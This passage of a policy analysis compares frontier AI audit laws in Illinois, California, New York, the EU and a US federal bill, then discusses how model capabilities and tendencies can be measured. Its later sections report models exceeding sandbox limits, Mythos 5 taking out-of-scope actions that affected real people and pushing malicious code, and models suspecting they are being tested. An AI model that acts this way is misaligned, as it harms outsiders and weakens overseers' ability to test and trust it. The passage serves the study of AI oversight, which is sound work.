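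In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce similar risks (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the Commission counted the law's newness in the company's favor when setting the fine. Uncertainty about a new duty therefore reduced the penalty but did not excuse the breach.

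The Commission fined AliExpress and Temu for serious breaches, but neither fine contradicted a favorable first-round audit. AliExpress's first auditor had withheld its conclusions, and Temu had not yet been required to have an audit.

### What a fixed scope and published reports repaired

Researchers could count the audit opinions for every platform that published a report and see which reports were missing. Nobody can do this in New York. They could also see that X had replaced a critical auditor, and that Facebook tolerates six violations a year before it calls a user a frequent offender. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how regulators used the first reports to list the most common risks across platforms. A Commission official judged the first round largely a success and said that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi,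 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*).

The audits were published, but they were not comparable. Before the first round, the Global Network Initiative warned in *Ensuring Digital Services Act Audits Deliver on Their Promise* that a lack of shared definitions and benchmarks would make the audits less rigorous. Chapman (2025) concluded afterwards, in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, that the audits' effectiveness depended on which firm did the work and how it defined the key terms. Platforms also divide up the risks differently. Google used its own 40 risk statements to define the areas that the law lists, according to CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*. *Click, Branch, Audit* (September 2026) still described methods for assessing systemic risk as missing.

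Readers also cannot tell whether a change in opinions reflects a change in the platform. In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion. A year later, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of negative conclusions. Wikipedia's compliance may have worsened, or the auditor may have tested it more strictly. KPMG's counting could also explain part of the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article.

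## What frontier AI laws require to be audited

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. The auditors will judge whether a company obeyed the law, including whether it followed its own safety plan. The law does not require them to judge whether the company's models are safe. California and New York require a similar plan but no audit. A voluntary European code calls for outsiders to test the models themselves, and under a bill in Congress, licensed inspectors would judge whether the largest developers' plans are good enough.

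### What counts as a catastrophic risk

New York City's council never defined bias, but the state laws on frontier models do define their property. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must do one of three things:

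- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has almost the same wording (New York State Senate (2026)), and both states largely followed California's SB 53 of 2025.

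The definition has some odd exclusions. Ten incidents that each kill 40 people would not count. An attack on a power grid in which criminals direct the model at every step apparently wouldn't count either, because humans are supervising the model and the first item doesn't mention cyberweapons. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab objects that harms such as mass fraud and disinformation may never cross the threshold in a single incident.

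A more serious gap for an auditor is that no state specifies how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material", or how much risk is acceptable. A developer and its auditor could agree that a plague would be a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one matters, even if that chance could be measured accurately.

Illinois's rules on who is covered are much clearer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The duties to write a safety plan and hire an auditor apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither threshold depends on how customers use the model, so Illinois avoids the main cause of null compliance in New York City.

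Large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them. A company could stay off the list by disputing how much computing power it used, which outsiders can't easily check. A start-up with little revenue needs no audit, even if its model is dangerous.

### An Illinois audit, step by step

The developer must first write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the decision to release a model, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models.

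DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that Illinois generally chose the stricter version where California's and New York's laws differ. The framework requirement is an exception, because New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while Illinois requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

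Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every new model's knowledge of biology, and to add a filter against dangerous requests if the model scores above 60%. The developer chose the test, the 60% threshold and the filter. The law requires the developer to have thresholds but does not specify what they should be.

Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later, the developer must hire an outsider every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the developer to follow its framework, publish a report on each new model, and regularly summarize the risks from internal use. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections,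 although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering the whole act.

The auditor then compares what the developer did with what it promised. If a model scored 70% and the developer released it without the filter, the developer violated its framework. If the model scored 55%, the developer complied, even if the auditor thinks a model scoring 40% is already dangerous. The developer also decides which outside standards to adopt, whether its safeguards are adequate, and when a change to a model is big enough to require a new public report.

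The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to examine the risk itself. Suppose the developer publicly cites the 55% score as evidence that its model poses very little biological risk, although its own scientists have reported that the test misses most dangerous knowledge. An auditor could conclude that the statement was misleading. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor's disagreement alone would not establish a violation.

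Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist yet for frontier AI frameworks. Auditors must also assess in detail the company's "internal controls", a term the act barely explains, as DLA Piper notes. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a developer that missed one test out of thirty had "substantially complied".

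The auditor must sign a report that answers that question, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and describes the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe in general terms what it removed and justify removing it.

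DLA Piper finds no explicit right for the state to see the full report. The drafters exempted unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so they may have expected officials to obtain some anyway.

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. An unfavorable report is not itself a violation, but it may describe one. A company that broke its own framework would struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice, because it wrote the framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a published failure may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

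### How California and New York ended up without audits

California came close to requiring the same kind of audit. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, a working group he commissioned recommended third-party assessments. According to *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to the new bill implemented this recommendation by requiring yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

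By September the bill no longer required audits. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this was one of several ways the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that the late changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later said he couldn't recall many of the details. The final law cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

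Industry gave its reasons most fully in a letter about a different bill, AB 1405, which would create a state register of AI auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no comprehensive standards for audits, no rules of conduct for auditors and too few resources for such complex work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the letter as a possible reason California had never enacted an AI audit requirement, although lawmakers had also included one in earlier versions of bills on health software and companion chatbots.

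The objection was largely accurate, but it does not explain why a duty starting in 2030 had to be removed. Lawmakers had chosen that date to address the same problem, and auditors are more likely to write standards and train staff if they know that clients will need audits.

Without audits, California will have to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether developers comply, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* pointed out. Employees may know more than any auditor, but they have to be willing to risk speaking up, whereas an annual audit happens whether or not anyone complains.

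New York's RAISE Act contains no audit duty, either in the text the legislature passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) or in the amended version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended act requires only that a framework describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its risks. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* wrongly listed third-party audits among the requirements when the legislature passed the act. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written after the governor signed it, also wrongly mentions audit obligations.

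An earlier draft seems to have required audits. The June text still requires a safety protocol to enable the developer "or third party" to comply with the act, which makes little sense unless a third party once had duties under it. The legislature therefore appears to have dropped the requirement before the vote, not in the later deal with Governor Kathy Hochul.

That deal also removed two provisions an auditor would have valued. The June text required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it banned the release of any model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The deal also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

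According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The ban on unreasonable risk was unspecific, but lawmakers deleted it rather than define "unreasonable", so the developer's own framework became the main standard for its conduct.

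New York's new oversight office can write rules and may consider requiring additional reports and publications. It could perhaps use that power to make developers publish any outside assessments they commission, but requiring them to hire an auditor would be harder to justify.

### Europe's code asks outsiders to test the model

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published in July 2025, gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

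That chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The company writes a framework, as in the American states, and in it defines its own tiers of risk and explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. At least once a year, it must assess whether it followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate. An Illinois auditor examines only the first question, but in Europe the company answers both itself.

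For each of these risks, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip outside testing if, for that risk, the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. Outside testing is also not required if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

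The second exception accounts for a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a company a reason not to search very hard for one. The code limits this by requiring the company to explain in a report to the Commission's AI Office why it has no outside evaluators.

Illinois and the EU have therefore given outsiders nearly opposite jobs. The Illinois law guarantees auditors access to "materials" but does not mention the model itself, so an auditor may read every test result without testing the model, and could miss a dangerous capability that a European evaluator would find. The European evaluator may never learn whether the company keeps its promises, which an Illinois auditor would check.

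The EU, however, backs outside evaluators with a stronger regulator. The Commission does not have to accept a provider's view of what risk is acceptable. It can evaluate a model itself and restrict or recall it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A federal bill that defines "acceptable"

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted a federal bill in July 2026 to define how much risk is acceptable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would create two levels of checking.

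The bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Most of the wording is the same, but the audit would cover only compliance with the developer's framework. A large developer is one with at least $1 billion spent on AI development and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. That would include some heavily funded companies with too little revenue to be covered in Illinois. The bill also adds cyberweapons to the list of things a model might help someone build.

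A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". At least every six months, the organization would assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

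Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $200 billion, and the verifier thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A natural way to apply the definition is to multiply the probability by the cost:

expected loss = 0.1 × $1 trillion = $100 billion

The benefits are greater, so the mitigation is acceptable under the definition. But suppose a $1 million filter would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1%. A literal reading of the definition does not require the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it, yet most people would call a company reckless for refusing to add it. The definition also allows more useful models to pose more danger.

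The answer also depends on an estimate that nobody can check. If another verifier puts the chance at 30%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the same model fails. The bill defines the standard but doesn't specify whose benefits count or whether deaths should be given a monetary value.

The bill does improve on Europe's platform audits, in which platforms set their own benchmarks, by requiring each verification organization to submit its benchmarks and methods to a new under secretary of commerce, who could license the organization only after finding them adequate. The under secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce an earlier result, and would have to revoke the license if models the organization had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. The bill would also protect licensed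 verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the risk of losing the license would be their main reason to be careful.

A very large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for each day it fails to hire a verifier, give it access, respond to its report or publish the findings, but not for falling short of an acceptable level. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. If the shortfall was less urgent, the developer would have to say how it planned to respond, and the verifier would give an opinion on the plan.

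The table compares these regimes:

| | What an outsider must check | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Compliance with the framework section, yearly from 2028 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California | Nothing | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Nothing | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
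| EU code and AI Act | The model, with exceptions | The developer, but the Commission can disagree | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER bill, large developers | Compliance with the framework, yearly | The developer | $1 million per day |
| FRONTIER bill, very large developers | Also whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | A licensed verifier, using the bill's definition | $1 million per day |

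Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Whether it passes also matters for Illinois, which lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits.

### California's commission

California has set out to write the missing standards. SB 813, which Newsom has signed, creates a commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. As the Assembly committee described the bill in July, the state would have to set up the commission by July 1, 2027, with members from industry, academia, civil society and labor, along with the attorney general and the head of the state's accountancy board.

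The commission would write minimum standards to help auditors judge whether a system complies with California law, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond what the law requires. Meeting an advanced standard would depend on whether a system's level of risk is "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affects. "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "acceptable", but the commission would be a standing body that reviews its standards every year, so it could define the word for one use at a time. The standards would be voluntary, and failing to meet one would not by itself make a company liable.

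The Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version unless lawmakers amended it, saying that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields from health care to transport. It preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber has a good point about expertise. But it had also opposed audits because standards were missing, and if lawmakers accept both arguments, audits of fast-changing models will have to wait years for standards.

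Developers have moved toward stronger checks. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. In 2024, according to the Assembly committee, Anthropic thought it was not yet obvious what standards an AI system should have to meet. By June 2026 it was proposing that independent evaluators review a developer's published risk report and say whether they disagreed with its risk estimate. An evaluator could do this without a legal definition of acceptable risk, because they would be judging a specific estimate the developer had made.

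### Whether it is hollow to audit a company's own promises

Schwab argues that punishing a company for breaking its own framework rewards the company that promises least. A developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" can hardly break its promise, while one that promises a filter above 60% can. She compares an audit of compliance alone to a detective who checks only whether a suspect's alibi is self-consistent. Her post is about New York, but the Illinois audit has the same weakness.

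Her argument has a long history in the study of auditing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits spread through Britain's public services in the 1980s and 1990s. Quality in a school or hospital is hard to observe, so auditors increasingly examined the organization's own systems for controlling quality. Organizations then put effort into making those systems easy to audit. The audits could reassure the public while revealing little about the teaching or the medicine. Illinois requires this kind of audit when it orders a detailed assessment of a developer's internal controls.

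The sociologist Lauren Edelman found something similar in American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work without saying clearly what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), based on a survey of 346 organizations, she showed that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies. Some of these measures changed how employers treated people, but such measures could also be largely symbolic.

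*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of anti-discrimination policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the policies worked. They were especially likely to do this when a case depended on something they could not observe directly.

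Catastrophic risk is even harder to observe than discrimination, because the disaster has usually not happened. After an accident, a developer could cite several years of favorable audits as proof that it had been careful. The Illinois act does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so those audits would not be a legal defense, but they might still persuade a judge or jury.

This research does not show that the Illinois audits will be worthless. Power mainly interpreted how auditing had developed rather than measuring how often audits fail. The judges in Edelman's study gave employers credit for having a policy, whereas an Illinois auditor must check whether the developer followed its framework. Internal structures also sometimes work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private workplaces over three decades and found that making particular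 people responsible for diversity raised the shares of women and Black people in management more than diversity training did. Illinois auditors must examine whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework, which is closer to assigning responsibility than to training.

Supporters of the law present it as a way to make developers disclose more, rather than as a way to certify models as safe. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that it replaces blind trust with "verifiable disclosure". Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against its written promises, compare its thresholds with those of other developers, and ask why they differ. Legislators can later make the best promise a minimum for all developers. From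 2029 the emergency management agency must report every year on developments relevant to the act and recommend any changes it thinks necessary.

Europe's platform audits give some support to this reply. Facebook's audit report stated the company's definition of a frequent offender, so people can now object if they think it is too lenient. But California's legislature removed an audit requirement more than four years before it was due to take effect, so lawmakers may not tighten weak promises even when they can see them.

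The reply also works only for promises specific enough to break. If the developer in the earlier example raises its threshold from 60% to 80% shortly before releasing a model that scores 70%, the auditor will have to find that it complied. But the developer must publish the new threshold and a justification within 30 days, so everyone can see the change and judge the reasons for it. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the developer could have made the same change without telling anyone.

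## How far frontier model properties can be measured

An Illinois auditor can check whether a model's test score is below the danger threshold its developer set. Whether a low score means the model is safe depends on how good the test is. Testers can establish fairly well what a model can do, but they have more trouble establishing what it tends to do, and much more trouble estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

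### Reliability and construct validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives much the same answer, including when somebody else repeats it. It has construct validity if it captures the intended property. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade other models, links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in a large bank of biology questions. Two testers each draw 200 questions at random and put them to the model. Their scores will differ by at least five points about a third of the time, so one tester could easily find the model above a 60% threshold and the other below it. Longer tests would largely solve that problem, but they could still be invalid, for example if the questions ask for textbook facts while the real danger comes from help troubleshooting failed experiments.

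Poor validity and poor reliability need different fixes. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that a measure with poor validity may still work well for another purpose, while one with poor reliability may be based on a sound theory and need only a better test.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas from the social sciences to computing and divided construct validity into seven parts. Applied to the biology test, they become seven questions:

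| Kind of validity | What to ask about the test |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a plausible test of dangerous knowledge? |
| Content | Does it cover everything relevant, such as planning and troubleshooting as well as facts? |
| Convergent | Do models that do well on it also do well on other tests of dangerous knowledge? |
| Discriminant | Does the score partly reflect something else, such as skill at multiple-choice questions? |
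| Predictive | Do high-scoring models give people more useful help in a real laboratory? |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what is already known, for example that models trained on more biology score higher? |
| Consequential | What will developers do once the score has consequences for them? |

According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Jacobs and Wallach showed that fairness measures routinely capture something other than their stated target, much as New York's impact ratio can reflect a recruiter's decisions instead of the tool's.

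Tests of language models have similar weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. In about half of the articles, the property being measured, such as reasoning or harmlessness, had a vague or contested definition. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Without an error margin, an auditor can't tell whether a score of 61% is really above a threshold of 60%.

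Most of these benchmarks were built for research, and their designers never claimed that a law could rely on them. But the Illinois act lets developers choose their own tests, and they may well choose familiar ones. The benchmarks they might choose could be checked beforehand. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant questions to examine 56 benchmarks together.

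### What a model can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack computer networks. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and gives a model a goal inside them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from a security firm, and did not plant any way in. The models started with a machine connected to the network but no network account, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin's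 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Chance is unlikely to explain these results, because a model with a 75% success rate would succeed in 12 runs in a row only about 3% of the time. Results on the earlier range, The Last Ones, were less clear. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so those runs alone could not establish that the model had improved. A second range gave better evidence, because the newer version solved it in three of ten attempts and no earlier model had solved it.

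*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test conditions, which affect what the success on Zero Energy means. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today. But the models had no human help, and AISI thinks that a larger budget or better supporting software could have improved their results.

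AISI had also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is therefore weak evidence that they could have broken in from outside, but better evidence of what they can do once inside and of how they compare with GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

A second tester reached a similar conclusion about the difference between the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used challenges on real software and hardware, among other tests:

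| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests, which is some evidence of each test's convergent validity. But the tests would give quite different impressions of the model's absolute level, since one has a perfect record and the other has a row of zeros. Both models also did slightly better on challenges labeled hard than on those labeled medium. If that isn't chance, the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, and solving "hard" challenges would be a poor trigger for a developer's promise to add safeguards.

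Scores on fixed tests also go out of date. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may simply be harder. Either way, an auditor who reported only the perfect score would mislead readers about how the model performs on newer flaws.

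An auditor with enough access could certify that a particular version of GPT-6.2 Astra took control of this network in 12 of 12 runs, with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. That finding would be narrow but useful. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability under its own framework, and AISI said its results supported the rating.

Certifying that a model cannot do something is much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed because it lacks the ability, or because it needed more time or better tools. The auditor can report how hard the testers tried, and a test that stopped after an hour should count for less than one that ran for two days. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. Yet Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time to study models before release.

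### What a model tends to do

A law may also cover how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its limits. One success proves that a model can do something, but its tendency to do it is a rate that depends on the situation.

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running a model. Anthropic counted how often models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives the rates as 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

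The drop from 39% to about 3% is large enough to be informative, but none of these figures is the rate at which a model will exceed its limits in ordinary use. Suppose a model exceeds its limits in 40% of scenarios where the permitted method fails and 1% of scenarios where it works. Its overall rate is 20.5% if the permitted method fails in half the test scenarios, but 4.9% if it fails in a tenth of them. The result therefore depends on the mix of scenarios, which no law specifies.

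A second measurement of Mythos 5 comes from an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access deliberately left on. The model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about half the rate in Anthropic's sandbox test, but the consequences were more serious because some of the actions affected real people and organizations, while the sandbox test did not involve outsiders. An auditor who reported only the rates would miss this difference in severity.

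Models may also suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models did, and said this made the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

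Another measure of suspicion gives a much lower figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of transcripts at least a 6, meaning that the awareness seemed to affect something the model chose to do. For Opus 5.5 the share was 36%.

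A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, so the two figures could both be right. But an auditor's conclusion may depend heavily on which one they use. Let *m* be the share of test cases in which a model exceeds its limits and *s* the share in which it suspects a test. In the worst case, all the violations occur when it suspects nothing, and its rate in those cases is

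m / (1 − s)

With a measured rate of 3.1%, this worst case is

0.031 / (1 − 0.43) = 5% or 0.031 / (1 − 0.96) = 78%

The three figures come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. The true rate could also be 3.1% whether or not the model suspects a test. The calculation only illustrates that if a model nearly always suspects a test, the tester has few cases that show how it behaves when it doesn't.

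The worst case also assumes that suspicion makes a model behave better, but the AISI incident suggests that it can make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. If a model harms people because it wrongly believes they aren't real, a tester can't dismiss the behavior as a product of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

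They also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a different measure from watching what it does, and an audit that only asked questions would have made this model look better than it was. Other companies' models showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Newer models did better in this kind of test. Expert teams at Anthropic and AISI had access to the models, studied why they improved, and agreed on what the models did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the teams disagreed on whether improved training or awareness of the test was responsible. Cheema mainly complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. To measure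 this, Anthropic would need to compare the model's behavior in cases that are as similar as possible except in how much they look like tests.

Scoring also introduces errors. When one model judges another's transcripts, the result depends on the validity of both the judge and the scenario. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that such errors compound over the several stages of an automated test. An auditor could limit these errors by having people grade a random sample of the same transcripts and publishing how often they disagreed with the judge.

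For now, an auditor could certify that a given version of a model exceeded its limits in 3.1% of a published set of scenarios, and that an older version did so in 39% of them. The auditor could also certify that a model has misbehaved, as Mythos 5 did, but not that a model is honest or that it will stay within its limits once people are using it.

### How likely a catastrophe is

The state laws define which disasters count as catastrophic, but an auditor can't observe how likely one is. The probability depends on what the model can do, but also on who uses it, how many users want to cause harm and how well the safeguards work.

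Results for two OpenAI models illustrate the difference. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Combining these figures with Irregular's results on hard challenges gives a rough picture of how often an attacker would both get past the refusals and succeed:

| | Not refused | Succeeds on hard challenges | Both |
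|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 17% | 7.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 39% | 3.3% |

The requests and the challenges come from different tests, so the last column is an illustration, not an estimate. On these numbers, the newer model is more than twice as capable but about half as useful to an attacker. If more than twice as many people tried to misuse it, the total harm would rise. If thieves copied the model and ran it without safeguards, only the middle column would matter. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, so the first column varies by user.

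Rare events are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a harmful outcome occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials that resemble real use and never produce that outcome. This is possible for some harms, but nobody can run even one realistic trial of a plague or a loss of control over a model. A few years of worldwide use without such an event would provide little evidence about a risk of 1% per year.

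Risk assessors therefore break the probability into steps and estimate each one. If there are four steps, and each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of 3^4 = 81 in either direction. A careful assessor who calculated a risk of one in 8,100 would publish a range from one in 100 to about one in 650,000, and a regulator could not tell from that range whether the risk is acceptable.

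Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as "low". An auditor could check the support for that rating, including whether the released product has the safeguards Anthropic tested, whether someone else can reproduce the refusal rates, and whether the rating follows from the evidence. Some developers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But the auditor couldn't give reasonable assurance that the probability of a catastrophe is below some number, because two competent people's estimates from the same evidence could differ by a factor of ten or more.

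### When two measures rank models differently

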